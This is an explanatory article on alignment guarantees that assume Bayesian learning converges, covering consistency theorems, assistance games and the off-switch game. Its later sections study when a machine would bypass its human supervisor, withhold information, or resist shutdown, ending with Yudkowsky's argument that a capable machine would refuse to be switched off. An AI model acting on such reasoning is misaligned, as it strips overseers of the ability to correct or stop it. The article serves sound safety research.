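# AI alignment guarantees that assume learning converges

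## When a learner settles on the truth: definitions and the theorems of 1949 to 1986

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Some of its researchers write down a simplified model of a machine and its surroundings, then prove that the machine will behave safely in that model. Many of these results have the form "if the machine learns X, it will be safe", where X may be how the world responds to the machine's actions or what the people around it want. Such results are attractive because the machine learns X from data, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

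*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail to block an AI system's action when the chance of harm is too high. Nobody knows the true chance, so the guardrail weighs many theories of the world by the evidence for them and uses the estimate of a cautious but plausible theory as an upper bound. In the simplest version, the bound is valid from some point onward, because by then the true theory has become the most probable one. Assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows at the start, depend on learning in a similar way.

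Even if an argument that a machine will be safe once its learning converges is valid, the machine can still be unsafe because its learning never converges. Statisticians studied when learning converges long before anyone applied the question to AI, and they had most of the relevant answers by 1986.

### Three kinds of convergence

Most of the learners in this literature are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data, and a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. After an observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are the *posterior*.

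*Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers and has prior probability above zero. It fails under *misspecification*, when no hypothesis the learner considers is true. *Identifiability* means that enough data of the available kind would single out one hypothesis. It fails when hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*, that is, when they predict the same data.

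A learner *converges* when, as data grow, its beliefs, predictions or behaviour settle on those that fit the truth. One of these can converge without the others. Suppose a machine has a steady job that earns 1 unit a day and a lever that it can pull once. Pulling the lever raises its earnings to 2 units a day for ever under hypothesis A, and ends them for ever under hypothesis B. The machine's prior gives A probability 0.4 and B probability 0.6, so pulling the lever is worth 0.8 units a day on average. This is less than the job earns, so the machine leaves the lever alone.

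Suppose that A is true. Both hypotheses predict 1 unit a day as long as nobody touches the lever, so the machine's predictions are perfect from the first day and its beliefs stay at 0.4 and 0.6. Its behaviour, however, stays poor. The usual measure of this is *regret*, which is how much less a learner earns than a stated benchmark policy would have earned over the same period. Against the policy of pulling the lever at once, this machine's regret grows by 1 unit every day. If B were true, pulling the lever would lead into a *trap*, a state from which the learner cannot recover the value it has lost. The machine can find out which hypothesis is true only by pulling the lever and risking the trap.

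Different safety arguments need different kinds of convergence. A guardrail must predict well the consequences of actions the system has not taken, and forecasting an uneventful routine accurately does not ensure that it can.

### Why the posterior moves towards the truth

Suppose the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution p, and the learner compares p with a rival q. Write w(p) and w(q) for their prior probabilities. After observations x₁, …, xₙ, Bayes' rule gives

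log-odds of p against q = log [w(p) / w(q)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)].

Each observation adds one term to the sum. A single term can be negative, since a false hypothesis sometimes gets lucky. The average of a term, when the data really come from p, is

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if p and q are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The log-odds of the truth therefore climb by D(p‖q) per observation on average, a fact that Bengio and colleagues use to discuss how fast their guardrail would learn. By the law of large numbers the odds themselves grow roughly like exp(nD).

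Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 3/4, and the rival hypothesis puts it at 1/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, and each tail divides them by 3. The expected result of 100 tosses is 75 heads and 25 tails, which multiplies the odds by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³. The prior hardly matters here. If the learner started out thinking the truth a million times less likely than the rival, about 25 tosses would make up the difference on average.

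Convergence can fail in four ways, each of which breaks an assumption of this derivation. The truth may lie outside the hypotheses considered, in which case w(p) is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. The data may never distinguish rival hypotheses, in which case D is zero and the log-odds do not drift. The experiments needed to separate the hypotheses may be too dangerous to run, as with the lever, so the learner never gets the observations it needs. Finally, the thing to be learned may keep changing, so there is no fixed p for the posterior to converge to.

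### What Doob, Blackwell and Dubins proved

Comparing hypotheses in pairs is enough when the list is finite, because the truth eventually overtakes every rival on it. This argument fails for an infinite list, because the truth might overtake each rival in turn while those it has not yet overtaken together always hold most of the probability.

Joseph Doob stated a very general theorem about this in 1949 but barely sketched a proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete one. The theorem applies to a family of distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The family must be identifiable, meaning that different values of θ give different distributions. There is also a mild technical condition that the probability of each event be a measurable function of θ. The value of θ is drawn from the learner's prior, and independent observations are then drawn from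 the corresponding distribution. Doob concluded that the posterior is *consistent* on a set of parameter values with prior probability 1. This means that if the true value lies in that set, the posterior probability of any neighbourhood of it, however small, tends to 1 with probability 1.

In outline, the proof tracks the posterior probability that θ lies in a fixed region of parameter values. On average, the learner must expect this probability to stay the same, since a learner who expected to be more confident tomorrow ought to be more confident today. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and a bounded martingale must converge to a limit. Here the limit is the probability the learner would assign after infinitely many observations. Those observations reveal the long-run frequency of every event, the frequencies determine the distribution, and by identifiability the distribution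 determines θ. So the limit is 1 if θ is in the region and 0 if it is outside.

The theorem's weakness is that it guarantees convergence only with probability 1 under the learner's own prior. A learner whose prior puts everything on a single value satisfies the theorem and is wrong if the truth is any other value. Miller reports this criticism but thinks it misses the point, because for a problem with finitely many parameters one can choose a prior that spreads over all their possible values, and the exceptions then have zero volume. He concedes that the theorem does not show whether any given parameter value is an exception, and that with infinitely many parameters the set of exceptions can be very large even when the prior looks sensible.

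The exceptions vanish when the true hypothesis has prior probability above zero, because it then cannot belong to a set whose prior probability is zero. So with a countable list of distinct hypotheses, realizability and independent data are enough for beliefs to converge. Bengio and colleagues take this approach in the simpler half of their paper.

Independence is a strong assumption for a machine that acts, since what it sees tomorrow depends on what it does today. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem that does not require it. Let P be the true distribution over entire infinite histories and Q the learner's. The theorem assumes that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every event to which Q gives probability zero also has probability zero under P. The learner has therefore ruled out nothing that can happen. Under this condition,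 the total variation distance between P's and Q's forecasts goes to zero with P-probability 1 as the shared history grows. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the forecasts cover the entire future path, so the learner's long-range forecasts converge to the true ones along with its forecasts of the next observation.

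Realizability implies absolute continuity. If the true environment P has prior weight w > 0, the learner's overall forecast Q satisfies Q(E) ≥ w·P(E) for every event E, so Q(E) can be zero only where P(E) is zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that without absolute continuity, this kind of merging essentially cannot occur.

The same inequality implies that the learner's expected forecasting errors, each measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all time, cannot exceed log(1/w). For a prior weight of one in a million, that limit is about 13.8. The bound does not restrict when the errors occur. A learner may forecast well for years and make its remaining errors afterwards, when the situation changes in a way that its past data had not covered.

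When the learner is a machine that acts, the theorem has a further restriction, which is central to much of the later literature. The histories in P arise from the true environment together with the machine's own policy, so the theorem covers only forecasts of what will happen along the path that this policy actually takes. It does not cover forecasts about untried actions. The machine with the lever meets every condition that Blackwell and Dubins set, and its forecasts agree with the truth perfectly, yet it will never know what the lever does. For the same reason, their proof does not use identifiability. Two hypotheses that agree along the path give the same forecasts of it, however much they disagree about everything else.

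### Priors that the data never overcome

A prior over a continuous range of possibilities usually gives probability zero to each single one, including the true one. Realizability in the strict sense then fails, leaving the weaker property that every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. One might hope that this weaker property is as good.

Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that when an observation has finitely many possible values, as with coins and dice, the posterior is consistent at exactly those parameter values whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability. He also showed that this result fails when observations can take infinitely many values. For any true distribution that spreads over infinitely many values, and any false distribution, there is a prior that gives positive probability to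 every neighbourhood of the truth and yet leads the posterior, with probability 1, to certainty in the false distribution. In the example that Diaconis and Freedman (1986) retell in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, but the learner becomes certain that the parameter is 3/4.

A learner can go this wrong, even with so much probability near the truth, because it has seen only finitely many of the possible values at any stage, and two distributions can agree closely on all of those while differing wildly on the rare values in the tail. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which governs how fast a hypothesis gains or loses probability, is sensitive to the tail. So a hypothesis that is close to the truth in the ordinary sense can still end up with much less probability than one that is far away. Freedman himself concluded that a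 prior with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" brings disaster.

Such failures are not rare in the mathematical sense either. Freedman showed in 1965 that the pairs of a prior and a true parameter for which learning works form a set of the first category, which means the set is topologically negligible. Nobody picks priors at random from the space of all priors, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The same line of work produced priors that are consistent at every parameter value, and Freedman showed that one can approximate any prior by a consistent one, at least when the observations are whole numbers.

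Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians objected that nobody would ever use a prior like Freedman's. In their 1986 paper, they answered with a prior of a type that practising Bayesians had recommended. They applied it to an everyday task, in which a statistician has measurements scattered symmetrically around an unknown centre and wants to find the centre without knowing the shape of the scatter. The prior for the centre is a normal distribution. The prior for the shape is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of putting probabilities on whole distributions, built here around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.

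Diaconis and Freedman found a smooth, symmetric and bounded scatter for which this goes wrong. Its highest peak is exactly at the centre, with a smaller peak on either side. With a large sample, the estimate is close to some wrong value γ about half the time and close to −γ the other half. The posterior behaves as if the errors were Cauchy, so it favours the centre θ that minimises the average of log(1 + (X − θ)²), where X is a measurement. If the measurements were +2 and −2 equally often, the true centre would be 0, but that average is smallest at θ = ±√3, or about ±1.73. The density in their example is a smoothed version of this. The plain average of the measurements would have been close to the true centre.

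An even simpler example dates from 1992. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) revives it because most people to whom the author mentioned such an example did not know one existed. Half the prior probability goes to the hypothesis that the data follow one particular continuous distribution H, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. A Dirichlet prior built around H spreads the other half over all distributions. The data actually come from a normal distribution centred on 5.

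A Dirichlet prior produces only distributions that repeat their values. If its strength parameter is 1, the probability that n observations are all different is 1/n!. Continuous data never repeat, so each new observation makes the flexible half of the prior less probable. The values themselves cancel out of the calculation, leaving odds of n! to 1 in favour of H. After ten observations, all near 5, the learner gives odds of 3,628,800 to 1 that the data are centred on zero. Although the prior may look odd, Diaconis and Freedman point out that priors of this form, half on a sharp hypothesis and half on a vague alternative, resemble those that Harold Jeffreys proposed for ordinary hypothesis tests.

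In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved that the posterior is consistent at a given truth if the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of that truth and if statistical tests can separate it from distant alternatives. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes her result as the basis of many modern ones. Unlike Doob's theorem, hers leaves no unspecified set of exceptions. This makes it more useful for a safety argument, but whoever makes the argument must know enough about the truth to say that her conditions hold there.

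Diaconis and Freedman still saw a use for Bayesian learning. They wrote that someone who really has a sharp prior should use it, and that in smooth problems with few parameters the data will outweigh the details of the prior. In problems with very many parameters, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They expected the same problem in large finite samples, but had not proved it. A machine that has to model the world at large, or human wishes at large, plainly faces a problem with very many parameters.

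### When no hypothesis is true

These results all assumed that the truth was among the possibilities, or at least arbitrarily close to them. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped that assumption. By the derivation above, if the data come from p, the log-odds of one false hypothesis q against another, r, change by D(p‖r) − D(p‖q) per observation on average. The hypothesis with the smaller divergence from the truth therefore gains. Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which in the usual cases consists of the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. The carrier may contain more than one hypothesis, and he gave an example in which the posterior then never settles on any distribution over them.

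Take the coin again, with the same two hypotheses as before: the probability of heads is 1/4, or it is 3/4. This time the coin is fair. The learner begins with equal probabilities. Each head still multiplies the odds of 3/4 against 1/4 by three and each tail still divides them by three, so the odds are

3^(heads − tails).

The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and the average drift is zero. The odds still tend to move far from even, because the difference between heads and tails is a random walk with mean zero and standard deviation √n after n tosses. After 100 tosses, an imbalance of one standard deviation is 10, for instance 55 heads and 45 tails. The odds are then 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, in favor of a false hypothesis, and they typically become more extreme with more tosses.

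| Tosses | Imbalance of one standard deviation | Odds for a false hypothesis at that imbalance | Chance that the learner is more than 99% sure of one false hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ to 1 | 99.6% |

Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proved a version of this in which each hypothesis is a range of biases and the ranges leave a gap around one half. In the limit, the posterior probability of "biased towards heads" is 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. If the ranges touch at one half, the posterior for the coin's exact bias converges to one half, which is correct. But the probability of "biased towards heads" does not converge, and in the limit it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

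The favoured hypothesis also keeps changing. A symmetric random walk returns to zero infinitely often, so the two false hypotheses never stop overtaking each other. The changes become rarer as the number of tosses grows. In half of all runs, the counts of heads and tails are never equal between toss 10,000 and toss 20,000. Someone who audited the learner over that stretch of such a run would see it favour one hypothesis throughout, nearly always with overwhelming confidence, and might reasonably report that learning had finished.

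Learning has also made the forecasts worse. At the start the learner gave each hypothesis probability ½ and so predicted heads with probability ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = ½, which is correct. After many tosses its forecast is almost always close to ¼ or ¾. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a post on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, contains the same construction with two normal distributions, where the learner again starts from the correct forecast and moves away from it.

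Exact ties are rare, and Autzen agrees that Bayesian learning is much better behaved when one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the other, because the closer one wins and stays ahead. But a near-tie looks like a tie for a long time. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.51, the drift overtakes the noise only after about 2,500 tosses. The learner then settles on 3/4, which is still far from 0.51. The harm depends on what the nearest hypothesis gets wrong. The same weblog post describes a learner that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2. It becomes certain of the correct mean but remains certain that the data are less variable than they are. This error is harmless for predicting averages but serious for judging the risk of extreme events.

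The natural remedy is to enlarge the set of hypotheses. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that, for a coin with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8, the problem disappears once the learner admits every value in between. But this remedy can also fail. The same paper cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford on classification with infinitely many parameters, where there are so many bad hypotheses that the posterior stays on one or another of them forever. Another remedy is to change how the learner updates. Bervoets, Faure and Renou studied a learner that updates more conservatively than Bayes' rule requires, and proved that its forecasts converge to the best available mixture of its hypotheses. For the fair coin, that mixture is half and half, so the forecast returns to ½. The guarantee covers only predictions, because none of the learner's hypotheses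 is true.

A learner's confidence is therefore no sign that it has converged. Suppose one learner sees 15 heads and 5 tails from a coin that lands heads three times in four, and another sees 55 heads and 45 tails from a fair coin. Both favour the hypothesis 3/4 over 1/4 at odds of exactly 59,049 to 1, but only the first is right. The error shows up only if someone checks whether the favoured hypothesis fits the recorded tosses. A coin with a 3/4 chance of heads would give 55 heads or fewer in 100 tosses about once in 90,000 attempts. Bayes' rule does not include that check, because it compares the hypotheses only with one another.

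## Assistance games and the off switch, from 2016

In an assistance game, a machine has to learn what a person wants. The approach responds to the old problem of people stating their objectives badly. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recall a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. They proposed giving the machine one fixed objective, the person's payoff, without telling it what that payoff is. The machine would serve the person better as it learned, and nobody would have to write the objective down correctly. They hoped that such machines would be helpful and "pose no unwarranted risks".

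In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already studied an assistant that sees a person's actions but not the person's goal. They treated the person as part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions to teach the assistant.

### The game and what its solution guarantees

Formally, an assistance game consists of

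⟨S, Aᴴ, Aᴿ, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person (H, for human) and to the machine (R, for robot). T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of things the person might want, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward both players receive if the person wants θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. γ is a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards.

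The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀. At every step the players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same payoff. The optimal pair of policies, one for each player, maximises the expected discounted total payoff.

This definition includes two of the assumptions behind the convergence theorems. The true θ never changes, and it comes from the machine's own prior, as in Doob's theorem, so the machine cannot be wrong about which wishes are possible. The definition does not require identifiability, so the machine may never learn which θ is true and may have to hedge. The guarantee is therefore that no other pair of policies does better on average for people whose wishes come from P₀. It does not cover anyone whose wishes lie outside that distribution.

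Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine can act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ. The person's earlier actions matter only through that posterior, so an error in it can affect everything the machine does. Computing the best actions is hard in general. Fern and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a single predictable result, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. The problem is easier when the person can ignore unhelpful actions. Fern and Tadepalli showed in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that a simple assistant's regret is then at most the entropy of its prior over goals.

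An example with office supplies shows why the person might teach the machine. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, in any mix, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 working alone would make two paperclips. A machine with a uniform prior that expected such behaviour would infer only that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that θ is close to one half and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second.

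### Deferring to a rational person

The best-known safety result about assistance games concerns shutdown. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal once someone switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that is uncertain about its goal would leave its off switch enabled.

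In the model, a machine is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution for it. The machine can act at once, which earns E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which earns 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch. A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U is not negative, so deferring earns E[max(U, 0)] on average.

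In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both alternatives, and the machine never loses by deferring. The advantage is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

When the action looks good on average, Δ equals E[max(−U, 0)], which is the expected harm that the person would prevent. It is positive as long as the machine thinks that the action might be harmful. This holds even for a machine that is highly confident, but the advantage shrinks quickly as confidence grows. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1, the formula gives these values:

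| Standard deviation of the machine's belief | Advantage of deferring over acting |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 |

A machine with no uncertainty left is indifferent between deferring and acting, so anything that makes deferring slightly worse leads it to act. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a penalty for consulting the person, which makes deferring worse for such a machine by exactly that penalty, however rational the person is.

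The argument that the machine will defer also depends on its expecting the person's decision to carry information about U. If it regarded a press of the switch as a random event, the expected value of deferring would be some fraction of E[U], which is never higher than the better of acting and switching off.

### Deferring to people who make mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person decides wrongly with probability e in either case. If the machine defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring therefore earns

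10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e),

while acting earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). The difference is 10(1 − p − e), so the machine prefers deferring to acting only while its doubt, 1 − p, exceeds the person's error rate. For a person who errs 5% of the time, the payoffs are as follows.

| Probability that the action is good | Deferring earns | Acting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 4 |
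| 0.9 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

Crossing the line at 0.95 takes little evidence. Suppose each observation triples the odds or divides them by three, as a coin toss did in the earlier examples. A machine that starts at even odds then needs only three more favourable observations than unfavourable ones, which brings the odds to 27 to 1.

To serve people well, a machine has to learn what they want, but learning reduces the uncertainty that gives it a reason to defer to them. People's error rate does not fall just because the machine has learned something, so if its beliefs converge on the truth, it will eventually stop deferring to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

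This is a fault only if the machine's confidence is unjustified. If the action really is good in 99 out of 100 such cases, acting at once gives the person 9.8 on average, while deferring gives 9.4. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, and giving the child an easy way to switch the car off would be reckless. But if the machine believes the probability is 0.99 when it is really 0.7, acting gives the person 4 on average, while deferring gives 6.5.

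People need the off switch most when the machine's beliefs are wrong, yet in this model the machine uses those same beliefs to decide whether to leave the switch alone. Under misspecification, those beliefs can be very wrong. A machine as sure of a false hypothesis as the earlier learner was after 55 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin would overrule anyone who errs more than about once in 59,000 decisions. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in the programmed set of reward functions remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

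A designer might try to keep the machine uncertain on purpose, for instance by programming it to treat its evidence as noisier than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the person's average payoff is highest when the machine is exactly as uncertain as a correct application of Bayes' rule would make it. Any further uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but lowers the payoff, more steeply when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their model the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with another source might disable the switch, learn U from that source, and only then decide whether to act.

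The error rate can depend on how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a person who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. An error rate of 5% when 10 units are at stake corresponds to a β of about 3.4. The same person would err 43% of the time with 1 unit at stake, but only about once in 6,900 decisions with 30 units at stake. Deference would then last longest when the stakes are highest. This is reassuring only if people get important decisions right, and the example of the toddler shows that some do not.

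Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They represented a fallible person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite wishes, which let them use standard game theory. The machine's best choice turns out to depend on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each of those two cases. Acting is better than deferring if

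P(good) × P(person stops a good action) × average gain > P(bad) × P(person stops a bad action) × average loss.

The left side is the benefit the machine expects to lose by asking, and the right side is the harm it expects asking to prevent.

A confident machine is therefore most inclined to bypass a cautious supervisor. With p = 0.99 again, and gains and losses of equal size, the machine won't defer to a person who stops slightly more than 1% of good actions, even if that person catches every bad one. It will still defer to someone who lets most bad actions through, as long as they never stop a good one.

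Unequal stakes have the opposite effect. If a good action gains 10, a bad one loses 1,000, and the person errs 5% of the time, the machine keeps deferring until it estimates the chance of harm at less than about 1 in 1,900. That is a much better guarantee than the one for equal stakes, but it requires the machine to know how bad the bad outcome would be.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the proof's more basic assumption that the machine values the information in the person's decision. Neth argues that a machine might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain that it will learn people's actual preferences. In Wängberg and colleagues' terms, a machine with that doubt assigns a lower probability to the person deciding correctly, so its uncertainty about U no longer ensures that it defers.

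### When the machine knows something the person does not

A rational person can still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. In their main example an AI assistant has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

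| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from the question. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0. The four cases are then worth +3, −1, 0 and +5, for an average of 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and under it the assistant acts without asking half the time.

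The assistant's beliefs have not converged in this example. When it runs legacy code, it thinks there is an even chance that doing so is harmful. In the original game, that much doubt would have guaranteed deference to a rational person. The original proof also assumed that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows.

The guarantee still holds where that assumption does. Garber and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies has the machine always defer if its observations add nothing to the person's, or if it can tell the person everything it has observed. The person does not need to know the full state of the world. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the person can read only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always asks before running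 code. When the person can read the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another game, letting the machine send one extra message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

Garber and colleagues also considered a person who infers nothing from being asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the machine may have an incentive to keep the person less informed.

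Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown can be bad for the person even though, by definition, it gives the person the highest payoff in the model. The modelled payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about, and by bypassing the person the machine removes a chance to find that out.

### Assistance games with real players

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) approximately solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The game is set in a version of the building game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The person and the assistant can both place and break blocks, but only the person sees the blueprint of the house they are building. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

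PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next, and a search procedure to plan from these predictions. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and reduced the person's building actions from about 200 to 158.

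The method needs a prior over goals and a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues supplied both. The prior came from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft when asked to build any house they liked. To model the person, they recorded 18 building sessions by five people, trained a network to imitate them, and combined it with planning so that the simulated person built about as fast as a real one. They compared eight models of the person. The original off-switch theorem relied on the person being rational, but the two models that treated people as rational or nearly rational were the worst at predicting what real people did, and assistants trained with them performed worst.

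Laidlaw and colleagues then tested their assistant with 16 people, who built houses it had not seen in training. The participants needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that the assistant removed similar blocks after they broke one or two wrongly placed ones.

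This is good evidence that a machine can learn goals well enough to be useful, even when the set of possible goals is huge and its model of the person is imperfect. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the prior suited the task, and the experiment did not test the assistant on other structures, such as bridges. The game also has no off switch, so the experiment could not show whether the assistant would let someone stop it. The assistant does treat a broken block as information about the goal, which is the mechanism that the off-switch argument relies on. Laidlaw and colleagues do warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, as they did in some PPO runs, could teach it to prevent the person from building.

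They suggested applying the same approach to chat assistants, with a language model playing the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes such a system, with the possible goals written in ordinary language. The assistant's internal model of the user is deliberately different from the simulated user in the tests. This is more realistic than testing an assistant that has a perfect model, although the internal model and the simulated user are both still language models.

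The model of the person can also determine whether correction is possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to this goal and a higher probability to the goal of having one block at the side and one on top.

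Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. If the person puts a block at the side, that move was certain under the true goal and had probability 1/2 under the other, so the robot's probability for the true goal rises to 1/3. This is still too low, and the robot puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Both sequences produce the wrong shape. The same happens whenever the robot starts out more than 2/3 sure of the wrong goal, whatever the person does.

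Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume the person chooses actions to be understood. Someone who wanted the other shape would have signalled it by placing a block on top, so a block at the side immediately identifies the true goal. They prove that this works whenever every goal has its own signalling action and signalling has no downside for the person.

The robot's certainty is then only as reliable as its assumption about the person. Someone who wants the other shape but isn't thinking about signalling will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then be certain of the wrong goal and add a second block there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot still gives people more control, whether or not they intend to teach it, because it responds more strongly to what they do. This holds in the example because a person who learns the convention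 can get either shape from any starting belief, while no convention would help with the first robot.

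## Deference that ends when the machine is sure, from 2017

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised the problem of fully updated deference as an objection to the off-switch argument. He pointed out that a machine can learn what people know without obeying them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains the objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games.

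### Why learning the goal beats obeying

In the post's main example, a machine assigns equal probability to people wanting blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The machine then rules out blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

Suppose a perfect result is worth 1 and the wrong product is worth nothing. Picking one of the two remaining products is then worth ½ on average, and so is making half of each. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue their real goal themselves, which is worth v. The machine therefore accepts shutdown if v is more than ½. With a thousand equally likely theories, v would only have to exceed 1/1000, so uncertainty seems to give the machine a very strong reason to defer.

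But the machine can also stay on, find out which theory is true, and then make the right product. This is worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost in finding out, so the machine accepts shutdown only if v exceeds 1 − c. The number of theories now matters only through c. A machine that is far more capable than people, and that can learn their wishes while losing little value, will refuse to shut down whether it has two theories or a thousand. Yudkowsky adds that a machine can foresee all this, so it may start resisting shutdown while it is still uncertain.

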